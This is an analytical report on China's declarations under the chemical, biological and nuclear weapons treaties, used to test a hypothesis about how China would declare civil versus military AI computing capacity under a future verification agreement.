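# China's civil and military treaty declarations as a guide to how it would report AI computing

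## What does the claim say, and what is a declaration?

China is a party to the three main treaties on weapons of mass destruction: the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under each treaty, or arrangements tied to it, China tells other governments or an international body something about what it has, but the amount it discloses varies greatly. China's State Council Information Office claims in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) that China has declared more industrial facilities and received more inspections under the chemical treaty than any other party. The U.S. State Department assesses in *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) that China ran an offensive biological weapons programme from the 1950s to at least the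 late 1980s and has never disclosed one in its yearly reports. China publishes no figures on its nuclear weapons.

Some observers extend this pattern to artificial intelligence (AI). Training an advanced AI system takes a lot of computing capacity, and researchers have begun to work out how governments might report that capacity to one another and check the reports. No treaty yet requires such reports. These observers reason that if one did, China would declare the capacity in its national computing power network, a programme to link data centres across the country so that the state can monitor and share their capacity. It would not declare the machines that its armed forces and most sensitive laboratories use.

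The civil-military rule is the testable hypothesis that, if a treaty obliges China to report its AI computing capacity or an international body invites it to, China will report nearly all of its civil, commercial and foreign-linked capacity but leave out its military programmes, past and present. "Foreign-linked" covers data centres that foreign companies own, supply or rent.

The claim fails if a large civil data centre is missing from the declaration or a military one is included. "Nearly all" allows for clerical errors and missing small sites, but not for a missing cluster big enough to train a leading AI model. Some sites are hard to classify. A commercial data centre may rent machines to the army, and a state laboratory may do both weapons research and weather forecasting, so someone defending the claim could relabel each missing site as military after the fact. The test is fair only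 if researchers classify each site by who owns it and what they do there before checking whether China declared it.

The part of the claim about past programmes is harder to apply to computing. The chemical treaty and the biological reports both include questions about past programmes, but a declaration of computing capacity might cover only the machines running now. If so, that part of the claim would not apply.

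### How declarations work

A declaration is a formal statement that a state makes to a treaty body or to other states about its facilities, materials or activities. The government files it, even when a private company owns the facility. American chemical firms above certain thresholds, for example, must report each year under federal regulations and admit inspectors. Information can be withheld at each step, and a government cannot declare what its own firms have hidden from it.

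The more dangerous an item is, the more detail a state must declare about it. *Declaration Requirements of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tanzman and Kellman 2000), a paper for a seminar that China hosted in Beijing, describes the rules for chemicals, which the convention sorts into three lists, or schedules. For the tightly controlled chemicals on Schedule 1, a state must give the precise location and a detailed technical description of each facility that makes them. For Schedule 3, which includes chemicals that industry makes in bulk, it must name a plant site and give its location and main activities if a plant there makes more than 30 tonnes of a listed chemical in a year. A state can lawfully leave a site out of its Schedule 3 declaration if no plant there exceeds that threshold, so anyone checking the declaration for omissions needs to know the threshold.

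Some declarations are legal duties, and others are political commitments, which have no force in international law. The US State Department uses "compliance" and "violation" only for legally binding agreements, and "adherence" for political commitments. The difference affects how states behave. For example, the yearly reports under the biological weapons treaty are a political commitment, and in 2024 a little over 110 of the 186 parties filed one.

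A duty to declare can be binding whether or not anyone inspects. Inspectors can check a declaration for correctness, meaning that what the state has declared is true, and for completeness, meaning that the state has declared everything it should have. The terms come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons. Where a state has accepted inspection of all its nuclear material, the IAEA (2013) says it has the right and the obligation to verify both.

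Completeness is much harder to check than correctness. To check correctness, an inspector goes to the places on a list and counts what is there, but checking completeness means looking for things that are on no list. IAEA inspectors historically began with the correctness of a state's first report. In 1991 the agency uncovered a covert nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, and in 1995 its board reaffirmed that inspectors should verify completeness too (U.S. Department of Energy, 2021). Having the authority to look did not remove the practical difficulty. According to an article in the IAEA's own bulletin, the agency cannot deal effectively with completeness unless the state cooperates to a high degree.

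### The chemical, biological and nuclear regimes

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires every party to declare any it has, along with certain weapons activities since 1 January 1946. Each year, parties must also declare a large part of their ordinary chemical industry. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, sends inspectors to declared sites, and a party that doubts another's compliance can request an on-site "challenge" inspection.

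The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, treats this as a weakness in both deterrence and detection. Instead of inspections, the parties agreed in 1987 to exchange yearly reports, called confidence-building measures (CBMs). The reports are due by 15 April and include forms on research laboratories, biological defence programmes, vaccine plants and past offensive or defensive programmes, according to *How to submit*, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' guidance for governments.

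The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, divides its parties into two classes. States without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA inspection, known as safeguards, on all their peaceful nuclear material. China belongs to the other class, the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Each of the five has a voluntary offer agreement with the IAEA, under which the state chooses the civil facilities that inspectors may visit.

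The agency's yearly findings reflect this division. For China and the other four nuclear-weapon states, the IAEA's conclusion for 2024 covers only material in "selected facilities". The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International explains that the agency does not have access to all nuclear facilities in those countries. The conclusion also allows for material that a state has withdrawn from safeguards, which the agreements permit. So the IAEA can vouch for the sites China offers, but it draws no conclusion about whether the list of sites is complete, and China has not accepted any duty to make it complete.

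### Compute, and why governments might want it declared

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from AI chips, which perform very many simple multiplications and additions at once. A training cluster is a group of these chips, often thousands, wired together to work on a single model. The usual unit for its speed is the PFLOPS, a quadrillion (10^15) arithmetic operations a second.

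Suppose one chip has a rated speed of 1 PFLOPS. A cluster of 10,000 chips then has a rated capacity of 10,000 PFLOPS, or 10^19 operations a second. Chips rarely reach their rated speed in real work. If this cluster averages 40 per cent of it over a training run of 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), it performs roughly 3 × 10^25 operations. A government could declare the cluster's rated capacity without declaring how much computing was done on it. Rated speed also depends on the precision of the arithmetic, because many chips run faster with less precise numbers. Chinese totals count rated capacity rather than use, and they usually refer to 16-bit numbers.

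The same cluster can illustrate what inspectors mean by "correct" and "complete". If China declared 10,000 PFLOPS at this site and the building held 12,000 chips, 2,000 more than that figure implies, the declaration would be incorrect. If the figure was right but China had an undeclared second cluster in another province, the declaration would be correct but incomplete. A visitor to the first building could find the extra chips, but nothing there would lead them to the second cluster.

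Many people see arms control agreements as a way to gain transparency and guard against surprise, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), though others believe they do little to restrain America's adversaries and restrain America too much. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed, applies the case for transparency to AI. Advanced systems could make weapons of mass destruction easier to build, or could slip out of human control. Two rival states might both prefer a rule that developers must test powerful models for these dangers before releasing them widely. But a state that holds back alone may fall behind, so neither will accept the rule unless it can tell whether the other is keeping it.

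Compute is convenient to count because the largest projects need so much of it. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to uses of thousands of AI chips over several months. They divide the checking into two parts, confirming that declared uses are what the state claims and confirming that there are no undeclared uses. These closely resemble correctness and completeness. The second part has to cover two cases, because a state might hide a whole data centre, or it might declare the data centre and hide some of the work done there.

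That last possibility is a problem for the civil-military rule. A factory that makes a weapons chemical needs the right plant and leaves residues, but a civil cluster can run a military job overnight and a commercial one in the morning on the same chips. China could therefore correctly declare every PFLOPS of a civil data centre while military work went on inside it. For compute, it has to be clear whether the claim is about machines or about what people do with them, and in the form given above it is about machines.

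### What can count as evidence

Since no compute declaration exists, the evidence has to come from China's conduct under the older treaties, and it is of three kinds.

China's own filings and statements are the most direct evidence. They show what the government chose to declare and when, but not what it left out, because an empty box on a form looks the same whether the government had nothing to declare or withheld something. In an extreme case, North Korea filed a biological report in 1990 indicating that it had nothing relevant to declare, while the State Department assesses that it has had biological weapons capabilities since at least the 1960s. A government's summary of its own good conduct needs the same caution. The Chinese white paper counts 701 chemical inspections by the end of 2024, which is good evidence that China opened the sites on its list but weaker evidence that the list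 was complete.

Inspectors' findings are better evidence because inspectors do not work for the state they inspect. But they can report only on places they may enter, which are mostly places the state has declared. Errors in other declarations can also hide a deliberate omission. Tanzman and Kellman warned that if many states file late or inaccurately, signs of a serious violation could get lost among the ordinary mistakes.

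Only assessments by rival governments, mainly the United States, regularly address omissions directly, but outsiders cannot examine their sources. The State Department relies on evidence from American intelligence agencies and puts some of its findings in secret annexes. Officials can take years to release more. The Associated Press reported in *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026) that an American official had given newly declassified details of an alleged Chinese test nearly six years after the event. China rejects these assessments. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, accused Washington of concocting such reports year after year, according to Xinhua's *US biggest disruptor to international arms control, nonproliferation system* (2025). The Federation of American Scientists also criticized an earlier edition of the State Department's report, in *The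 State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, for offering little evidence.

The American assessments still have some value, though some are firmer than others. The State Department distinguishes a violation, which it is satisfied has occurred, from a "concern", where the facts or the law remain uncertain. It asserts that China had a biological weapons programme in the past, but admits that it doesn't have enough information to decide whether China eliminated it. A reader can give the assertion some weight and still want corroboration from a source other than China's rival.

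All of this evidence is also likely to be biased towards military omissions. An omission can be shown only if someone else knows what the state left out, and intelligence agencies focus on weapons, so the omissions that come to light will tend to be military. If China had also left out a good deal of civil activity, fewer people would have been looking for it. The known record therefore tends to favour the civil-military rule whether or not the rule is true, and a military omission should count as weaker evidence for it than it first seems.

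Two other rules could produce much the same record. Under the obligation rule, China declares what a binding, inspected treaty requires and little more, whether the subject is civil or military. Under the sensitivity rule, China withholds whatever would reveal its strategic capacity or weaknesses, which can include civil facilities. Only cases in which China declared something military or withheld something civil can distinguish these rules from the claim and from each other.

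## What has China declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention?

Most of what China declares under the Chemical Weapons Convention concerns ordinary chemical plants. The rest covers two military laboratories that make small amounts of chemical warfare agents, a weapons programme that China says it has dismantled, and shells that the Japanese army left in China in 1945. The US State Department says China may have failed to declare one civil factory.

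### Industry

Each March, China reports to the OPCW on what its plants did the year before, and each September on what it expects in the year ahead. Factories enter their figures online, and officials at several levels of government check and manage the data. The office in charge is part of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also registers computing capacity.

In March 2016 China declared 1,347 industrial facilities, 26 per cent of the world total, according to the 2016 annual report of China's National Office for the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention. A chapter of that report, *Submission of National Declarations to OPCW*, lists 46 facilities under Schedule 2, which covers chemicals that a weapons maker could use but that industry needs in modest amounts, and 161 under Schedule 3. The other 1,140 belonged to a fourth category in Chinese law, for plants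 that make organic chemicals not on any of the convention's lists. China therefore declared about 85 per cent of the facilities because of their general ability to make chemicals.

China declared 1,855 industrial facilities in its 2008 report, about a third of the world total, according to the *China Chemical Overview* of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation. In 2023 it declared 1,450 plant sites. Of these, 1,390 were large enough to inspect, about 28 per cent of such sites worldwide, according to that year's *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The fall since 2008 could be due to mergers and closures, better sorting of plants below the thresholds, or missed filings, but we can't tell which from the totals alone.

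OPCW inspectors visit only a sample of the sites. They made 38 visits to China in 2016, 28 to industrial facilities and ten to places that held Japanese weapons. By March 2025 they had made 710 visits, according to a foreign ministry page, *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). China's State Council Information Office counts 508 visits to civil industrial facilities by the end of 2024.

The OPCW inspects a small share of China's declared sites each year. In 2016 it carried out 241 industrial inspections worldwide, among 5,220 declared facilities. The 28 inspections in China equalled about 2 per cent of its declared facilities, compared with about 5.5 per cent in the rest of the world. China has lately received 33 industrial inspections a year, and at that rate inspectors would need about 42 years to visit each of its 1,390 sites once.

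This does not mean that China obstructs inspectors, because most of its sites are in the category furthest from weapons and inspectors give more attention to riskier plants. When the pandemic limited travel in 2022, 14 of the 15 inspections under the convention's article on permitted activities were at Schedule 2 plants. China does resist making industrial inspections more burdensome. In 2023 it argued that any reform should add no burden on industry and should spread inspections more evenly among regions.

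China's delegation to the OPCW told the treaty's members in 2025 that China had received its industrial inspections "without a single issue requiring further attention". This self-assessment concerns whether China's declarations are correct more than whether they are complete.

The United States has made public only one specific gap in China's declarations, which came to light through an accidental spill. In its 2011 *Condition (10) (C) Report*, a yearly report to the Senate on compliance with the chemical treaty, the State Department wrote that a pharmaceutical factory in China had spilled nitrogen mustard 2 (HN2), a blistering agent on Schedule 1. China had declared neither the chemical nor the factory. The factory apparently made HN2 as a step towards a drug and used it up on site. In 2005 the treaty's members had agreed that making such an intermediate counts as production if it lasts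 long enough to be isolated. The department thought that China "may" have a duty to declare the plant and said that it would keep raising the question.

Denmark had run into the same problem when a private firm made HN2 as an intermediate in producing a painkiller. The Danish government found out only while preparing its declaration for 2009, and then told the OPCW. A government can easily miss a chemical that exists for a few hours inside a drug factory, so the Chinese case looks more like an oversight than concealment. China has also tried to help firms understand what they must report. According to its report for 2015, officials asked the China National Chemical Information Center to research product codes so that businesses could classify their chemicals correctly.

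American analysts look for undeclared civil plants. In its *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report* (2022), the State Department accused Burma of failing to declare three fertiliser plants and a methanol plant. It made no such accusation against China, which is modest evidence that China's industrial declarations have no large omissions.

### Military laboratories

Schedule 1 includes nerve agents and mustard gases. A state may still make up to a total of one tonne of them for research, medicine or protection. Defence scientists use them to test masks, detectors and antidotes.

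China's reports for 2015 and 2016 list production of Schedule 1 chemicals at two sites, both in its Institute of Chemical Defence. One is a "single small-scale facility", the convention's term for a plant built for this work with tight limits on its size. The other is what China calls its 10 kg laboratory. Each March China tells the OPCW what the two sites made in the previous year, and each September it reports what it plans to make there in the next.

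The institute belongs to the armed forces. NTI's *China Chemical Chronology* (2012) calls it the Institute of Chemical Defence of the People's Liberation Army, and the foreign ministry's 2023 report places it under the Academy of Military Sciences, the army's research academy. China's declarations therefore go beyond civil activity, since they include the institute.

OPCW inspectors have visited the institute, but the status of its small-scale facility is unclear from the public record. In July 2016 China notified the OPCW that it would close and dismantle the facility for safety reasons. But in September it filed 2017 production plans for both facilities, and in June 2019 the OPCW made a "technical visit" to the institute's small-scale facility. China may have built a replacement, but the Chinese accounts contain no explanation. The OPCW also carried out one Schedule 1 inspection in China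 in 2022. The foreign ministry does not name the site, but it was probably the institute if China has declared no other Schedule 1 producer since 2016.

The OPCW also depends on the institute's chemists to analyse samples that inspectors collect. It designated one of the institute's laboratories for this work in 1998 and another laboratory, at the Academy of Military Medical Sciences, in 2007. Both identified all four test chemicals and received the top grade in a proficiency test whose results the OPCW (2025) published last August. The institute has also hosted OPCW training courses for foreign officials. China has thus allowed international inspectors and foreign trainees into a military site that makes warfare agents, though this doesn't prove that the institute does no secret work.

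Since 2002 China has also filed a yearly report on its national programme of protection against chemical weapons. The State Department confirms the date and the yearly filing. Nobody appears to inspect the programme as such. China had received 621 inspections by April 2023, according to its foreign ministry. Of these, 475 were under Article VI of the convention, which covers industry and permitted Schedule 1 production, and the other 146 concerned Japanese weapons, so the total includes no inspections of the protection programme.

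### Past weapons production

For the period since 1946, the convention requires each state to declare its chemical weapons production facilities, any sites it built or used mainly to develop chemical weapons, and any chemical weapons it gave to or received from another state.

According to NTI, China declared when it ratified the convention in 1997 that it had once run a small offensive programme with small-scale production facilities, and it has maintained ever since that it dismantled the programme. This declaration is evidence against the civil-military rule, which predicts that China would leave out past military programmes.

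There is little public evidence that the OPCW verified the destruction of China's former production facilities. NTI describes them as "verifiably destroyed", but it cites a 2002 book by Eric Croddy, a weapons specialist, rather than an OPCW document. China's inspection figures do not settle the matter because they include no visits to former production plants. Inspectors may have visited the plants early on, and China may leave those visits out of its total.

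The strongest support for China's account comes from the US State Department. In 2011 it concluded that China "has made an accurate declaration in relation to its historical CW [chemical weapons] program", including how much agent China made and what it did with it. The department had voiced doubts about this a year earlier. Its conclusion is better evidence than China's own word because it comes from a rival government that changed its position after studying secret intelligence.

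The department still had one reservation. It wrote that China had not provided information on a "possible" transfer of chemical agents to another, unnamed country, and was unlikely to do so. If such a transfer took place after 1945, the convention required China to declare it, and the omission would be a military one.

Sources also disagree about when China filed its original declarations. NTI says China declared its production facilities in 1997, and China says it submitted all its initial industrial declarations on time. The State Department's more recent reports date China's initial declarations to 1998, which would be late, since China joined when the convention took effect and had 30 days to file. The dates may differ because China filed different parts of the declaration at different times.

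### Weapons abandoned by Japan

China has good reasons to declare the chemical weapons that Japanese forces buried or dumped at the end of the Second World War. Under the convention, the state that abandoned the weapons must supply the money, experts and equipment to destroy them, so each new site that China reports adds to Japan's obligations but adds little to China's. The declarations also show China as a victim and reveal nothing about its present military strength. By April 2023 China had filed 59 declarations on weapons found in more than 120 places. It regularly uses OPCW meetings to criticise Japan for missing four deadlines. In 2025 it asked the organisation to step up its monitoring of the destruction, although it wants no heavier inspection of its own industry. The destruction continues, and 2027 is a crucial year in the current plan. In May 2026 shells ruptured and contaminated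 the arms of two Japanese workers, according to an Anadolu Agency report reprinted by IDSA (2026), an Indian defence institute. Visits to these weapons made up nearly a quarter of the 621 inspections that China cites as evidence of its openness.

### American accusations and China's replies

American assessments of China's chemical activities have changed a good deal since the convention took effect. The State Department concluded in its compliance report for 2001, published in 2003, that China had an active offensive research programme, undeclared facilities and possibly an undeclared stockpile. China replied, as it still does, that it had dismantled its programme and that inspections had confirmed its good conduct.

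By 2005 the department still believed that China kept a "mobilization capability", meaning the means to start producing chemical weapons when it chose to, but no longer had enough information to decide whether an active research programme existed. Such a capability is hard to tell apart from a large chemical industry. The department later explained that it would look at purpose, and at signs such as a factory using a process that made no commercial sense but suited weapons production.

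In 2010 the U.S. State Department said only that it could not confirm whether China had fully declared its past activities. It made its favourable finding in 2011, and in March 2012 it listed no Chinese compliance problems. The department's list of countries not certified in compliance also omitted China (U.S. State Department, 2018).

The department did not publish the evidence behind the accusation or the retreat. American and Chinese officials had discussed the declaration since 1998, so China may have supplied convincing answers, or American analysts may have reassessed the evidence they already had. In its 2011 report, the department neither repeated nor withdrew its allegation from eight years before that China had an active research programme. The episode is a reason to treat early American suspicions as provisional, especially when the department uses words such as "possible".

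In 2021 the United States raised a different concern, saying for the first time that it could not certify China's compliance. It was worried about toxins, the poisons that living things make, and about pharmaceutical-based agents, drugs such as fentanyl that act on the brain and can knock people out or kill them when sprayed as an aerosol. In the 2022 report the department wrote that scientists at a Chinese military institute were making and testing such drugs and had expressed interest in military uses for them. In the *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report* (2024) it added that other Chinese research organisations were directing military research on animal venoms and marine toxins.

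The Washington Times (2025) reported that, according to the State Department, China "appears to be violating" the convention through this research. The department's own wording was more careful in 2022 and 2024, when it certified Burma, Iran, Russia and Syria as non-compliant but said only that it could not certify China's compliance.

The complaint has changed too. The 2003 accusation was partly about things China had failed to declare. The 2024 finding on China cites only the ban on developing or acquiring chemical weapons and identifies no missing declaration. In the same report, the department accused Burma, Iran and Russia of specific failures to declare. Fentanyl is on none of the convention's schedules, so a laboratory could study it for years without appearing in China's Schedule 1 filings, and the American suspicion could be right even if China's declarations are complete.

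China's recorded answers mostly concern policing. In talks in November 2023, it told American officials that it does not use fentanyl for law enforcement. In 2021 the treaty's members had decided, by 85 votes to 10, that spraying drugs of this kind is inconsistent with law enforcement as the convention understands it. China opposed the decision. China, Iran, Russia and Syria argued in a joint statement that the convention lets each state choose its own methods of law enforcement, as long as the types and quantities of chemicals suit that purpose. This legal argument concerns what police may do and does not address the American question about military laboratories. Before the 2023 talks, China had postponed a meeting in 2020 for unspecified "technical reasons" and cancelled another planned for early 2022.

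No inspection has tested the suspicion. Only a challenge inspection could reach an undeclared laboratory, and other types account for all the inspections in China up to April 2023. The United States prefers to try diplomacy first. Even inside the right laboratory, an inspector would have to work out what the research was for, because scientists working on an antidote may handle the same toxin and run many of the same tests as scientists working on a weapon.

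## What has China declared about biological defence and past biological weapons?

Defensive research is just as hard to tell from offensive research in biology, and no inspectors try to do so. China describes its biological work to other governments in yearly confidence-building measures (CBMs), which it says cover biological defence. The dispute is over a past offensive programme that the US government says these reports leave out.

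### The forms and who can read them

*BWC confidence-building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, describes the cover sheet and lettered forms that make up a report. In the first part of Form A, a government lists research centres and laboratories, and in the second it describes any biological defence programme, meaning research on vaccines, detectors and other protection against germ weapons. Form F covers past programmes. Form G covers vaccine plants, which matter because a factory that grows microbes for medicine might be able to grow them for weapons. A government with nothing to put on a form can tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare" on the cover sheet.

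The original forms, from 1987, covered laboratories, unusual outbreaks, scientific publications and contacts between scientists. Forms for biological defence, past programmes and vaccine plants followed in 1991. China began filing in 1989, so its first few reports had no form for declaring a past weapons programme, and the lack of a declaration in them doesn't indicate whether China had one.

Every party to the convention can read every report, but the public can read only those that governments choose to release. Governments filed 104 reports in 2023, of which 31 are public. It is unclear whether any Chinese report is public, so outsiders have to rely mostly on what the Chinese and American governments say China's reports contain. The American statements deserve more trust than usual here, because the State Department doesn't need secret sources to know what China has filed, and China could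 expose a false description by publishing the reports.

### What China says it reports

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), lists the main contents of China's reports: disease outbreaks, laboratories at the highest biosafety level, legislation, biological defence research, scientific publications and vaccine plants. The list matches every form now in use except Form F, which covers past programmes. Because the list ends with "etc.", the ministry may have left out Form F simply because China claims to have nothing to report on it. Either way, the omission is consistent with the American account that China has disclosed no past offensive programme.

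Other governments can check some of the civil entries against public information. In 2011 China had 36 vaccine plants, which could make nearly a billion doses a year, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *China Biological Chronology* (2013). A diplomat with access to Form G could compare that number with the number of plants listed there. In its latest compliance report, the US State Department (2025) does not accuse China of leaving out a vaccine plant or a high-containment laboratory.

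Military laboratories are the better test of the civil-military rule, but the evidence about them is indirect. China's defence ministry is one of the agencies that carry out the convention, so the armed forces have a channel for supplying information. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *China Biological Overview* describes an institute of microbiology and epidemiology in Beijing that belongs to the Academy of Military Medical Sciences. China calls the institute a biodefence research facility, which is the type of facility the second part of Form A covers. According to The Washington Times (2024), the academy is the main Chinese military organisation for biological defence, so a description of China's programme that left it out would contain little.

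The State Department accuses Russia of never having revealed any of its defence ministry's sites in its reports, but does not accuse China of this. This is another clue that China has probably declared at least one military biological laboratory, though no public list confirms it. If it has, this is a second exception to the civil-military rule, after the army's Institute of Chemical Defence.

The department identified one current gap in 2025, writing that China's reports lack information on research into marine toxins, the poisons that some algae, shellfish and fish contain. The US government first raised the subject publicly in April 2024, although an official told The Washington Times that it had known about the research for years. About a milligram of saxitoxin, the marine toxin that causes paralytic shellfish poisoning, can kill a person. Scientists also study such toxins to keep seafood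 safe.

It is hard to say whether China should have reported this work. Form A mainly covers laboratories at the highest level of containment, but research on dangerous agents often takes place at lower levels. Toxin research for biological defence would belong in the second part of the form, but a food safety project might not belong anywhere on it. The department says that the information is missing but does not say that China had committed to provide it. It also does not say whether the "Chinese institutions" that did the research are civil or military, although it says elsewhere that Chinese organisations direct military research on these toxins. The gap is therefore weak evidence for any of the three rules.

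### How other states fill in the forms

China files far more regularly than most parties. By 2024 it had filed 36 years in a row. Until 2021, at most half of the parties filed in any given year, and the number filing did not pass 100 until 2023. China's record is some evidence against a strict obligation rule, but a state gives up little by filing, because it can choose what to include.

Shearer and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University wanted to find out why the reports have done so little to build confidence. Between May 2023 and January 2024, they held 37 interviews with 53 people from 24 countries. Thirty-eight interviewees worked on or with national delegations, and the other 15 were independent experts. The researchers sorted the responses into 73 themes and looked for the most common ones.

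The researchers did not compare any state's report with what the state had, so the study gives a base rate for filing but not for completeness. The sample was also uneven. The researchers invited more than 160 people and offices in 87 countries, and 11 states declined. Of the 23 interviews with delegations, 17 were with states that file regularly. None of the named participants is a Chinese official, although a few interviewees withheld their names.

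Even so, many interviewees worried about inaccurate or missing information. Several said that without a legal duty, states share only what they want to. Some thought governments were unlikely to report anything incriminating, or anything that others could not find out elsewhere. If they are right, a Chinese report that left out a secret weapons programme would be fairly normal.

Interviewees also gave innocent reasons for gaps. Governments disagree about what counts as biological defence, translators render key terms differently, and small offices struggle to collect information from many ministries and companies. Nobody formally reviews the reports or asks a state to explain a discrepancy.

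Several delegations said they update the previous year's report each year. If China does the same, an omission from the early 1990s could have carried over ever since. China's failure to mention an offensive programme in more than thirty reports may therefore reflect a single decision, so treating each report as separate evidence of concealment would be a mistake.

### The alleged offensive programme

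The State Department's most detailed public allegations have come since 2022. In that year's compliance report, quoted by The Washington Times (2022), the department named two production sites, one in Beijing and one in Lingbao, Henan province. It said that the last working plant in Lingbao stopped operating in 1987, and that China had never declared either site or acknowledged the programme publicly or in diplomatic talks.

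The 2025 edition repeats most of this. It also lists the agents that China "reportedly" turned into weapons: ricin, botulinum toxins, and the bacteria that cause anthrax, cholera, plague and tularemia. The department "assesses" that the programme existed, but says only that historical information "suggests" where production took place.

Whether China broke the convention's ban on developing and producing biological weapons depends on when any offensive work ended. The ban did not bind China until it joined the convention on 15 November 1984. If all offensive work had stopped before then, China would not have broken the ban, but it would still have had to destroy its weapons or convert them to peaceful use. It would also have had a political commitment to report the programme once Form F existed. If the Lingbao plant was making weapons until 1987, China broke the ban for more than two years.

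In both the 2022 and 2025 editions, the department says that production took place at the two sites before China signed the convention in 1972. The convention opened for signature that year, but China did not sign it then, and the same passage correctly gives 1984 as the year China became a party. By 2025 the department had dropped the sentence about Lingbao closing in 1987, though it still says that the programme lasted until at least the late 1980s. It may have shortened the text or lost confidence in the detail. Without the Lingbao date, the public version contains nothing specific about what China did after it joined.

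### How the American wording has changed

The State Department has questioned China's compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention since 1993. In 2005 it wrote that "indications suggest" China had an offensive programme before 1984, and that China still kept "some elements" of an offensive capability in breach of the convention. Paula DeSutter, the official in charge of verification, repeated the charge about China's continuing capability to Congress in 2006, and China's foreign ministry rejected it the next day.

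In 2010 the department stopped alleging that China still had an offensive capability. But it began to treat the earlier programme as fact, and complained that China's reports did not document the programme or its elimination. In 2011, 2012 and 2014 it said that China's work had potential military as well as civil uses, but that the information did not establish any prohibited activity. The biological section of the 2018 report covered only Russia, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a research organisation in Washington. Profiles of other countries returned in 2019.

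The department then took a harsher tone. It again accused China of failing to disclose past offensive work, as The Washington Times (2020) reported. A year later it removed the word "potential" from its description of the military applications of China's research. The Washington Times (2021) took this as a sign of new intelligence and suggested that a Chinese military doctor who had defected might be the source. The department had restored "potential" by 2024, which makes new intelligence a less convincing explanation. The 2024 report also mentioned "possible development" of toxins for military purposes, whereas the 2025 finding refers only to research on them.

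The department's allegation about the past has therefore become firmer over twenty years, while its allegation about the present has weakened since 2005. In 2005 and 2010 it described a programme that existed before China joined the convention, but since 2022 it has described one that continued afterwards. It has not published the evidence for this change. It has also never accepted China's account of its past biological weapons, although it eventually accepted China's account of its past chemical weapons.

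### China's denial and the evidence from elsewhere

Chinese officials have said in speeches, formal documents and defence white papers that the country has never developed biological weapons. They often mention that China was itself a victim. Japanese forces used biological weapons there between 1937 and 1945, and estimates put the deaths at more than 250,000. At the convention's 1991 review conference, where the parties added the form for declaring past programmes, the Chinese delegation said that China's policy was not to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons.

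China may have made the same denial in its yearly reports. The State Department wrote in 2005 that it believed the earlier programme had existed "despite" Chinese declarations "to the contrary", which suggests that China had told the other parties there was none. In later editions the department says only that China's reports don't disclose one. If the programme existed, China's reports were incorrect if they denied it and incomplete if the form was left blank.

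Chinese replies to the compliance reports tend to focus more on American motives and conduct than on Beijing or Lingbao. In 2020, foreign ministry spokesperson Zhao Lijian compared the accusations to a thief calling others thieves, China Daily (2020) reported. He also said the United States alone was blocking talks on a protocol to the convention. Wang Wenbin, another spokesperson, dismissed the 2023 report as one of a yearly series of "so-called reports", according to Global Times (2023).

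China says that the convention needs a verification system, and it has recently submitted a working paper on one. However, when negotiators produced a draft protocol in 2001 that would have required states to declare certain facilities and admit visitors, China joined Iran, Cuba and Pakistan in objecting that the text promoted discriminatory export controls. China has since expressed regret that the negotiations failed. While the United States opposes a protocol, China can support verification in general with little risk of being bound by it, so its position is weak evidence that it would accept inspectors at its military institutes.

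Most public evidence about the old programme comes from the US government. The Nuclear Threat Initiative relies mainly on American reports in its account of the alleged programme. It also notes that China has the technology to mass-produce traditional biological agents and expertise in the behaviour of airborne germs, but many countries with a modern biotechnology industry have both. A 2014 scientific review with Chinese government funding discussed marine toxins as possible weapons, and a Chinese military textbook describes biology as a domain of military struggle. Both are evidence of interest in the subject but not of what happened at Lingbao decades earlier.

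In October 2008 the head of the National Security Bureau in Taiwan, another rival of China, told legislators that China had developed the SARS virus as a weapon. He retracted the statement the next day and apologised.

The American assessment is therefore credible but uncorroborated. Successive administrations have maintained it, and the department now names places and agents, but outsiders can't check these details. If the assessment is right, China left a past military programme out of its reports, as the civil-military rule predicts.

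But China did declare its former chemical weapons programme, which was also military. One difference is that the chemical treaty legally required the declaration and had inspectors, which supports the obligation rule. Another is that declaring the chemical programme in 1997 did not mean admitting a breach, because the chemical treaty was only just taking effect. If biological work continued into the late 1980s, declaring it would mean admitting that China had broken a treaty it had already joined. Governments can survive such an admission, as Boris Yeltsin showed when he acknowledged the Soviet biological programme in 1992, but China would also have to retract decades of denials.

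## What has China declared about its nuclear material and facilities?

Everyone agrees that China has nuclear weapons, so the nuclear record has no dispute like the one over Lingbao. Other governments want to know how many warheads and how much nuclear material China has. China lets inspectors into some civil plants and reports some of its nuclear trade. It reported its civil plutonium for nearly twenty years and then stopped. It has never given a figure for its warheads.

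### Civil plants open to inspectors

China signed a voluntary safeguards agreement with the IAEA in 1988. Under it, China gives the agency a list of civil facilities, and the agency chooses which of them to safeguard. A plant can therefore be on the list without an inspector ever visiting it.

In April 2026, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) that China had submitted 30 facilities. The ministry gave their types but not their names, and did not say how many of them the agency inspects. The facilities include one uranium enrichment plant, one nuclear fuel production line, pressurised water reactors (the usual kind in power stations), some research reactors, one heavy water reactor and one gas-cooled reactor.

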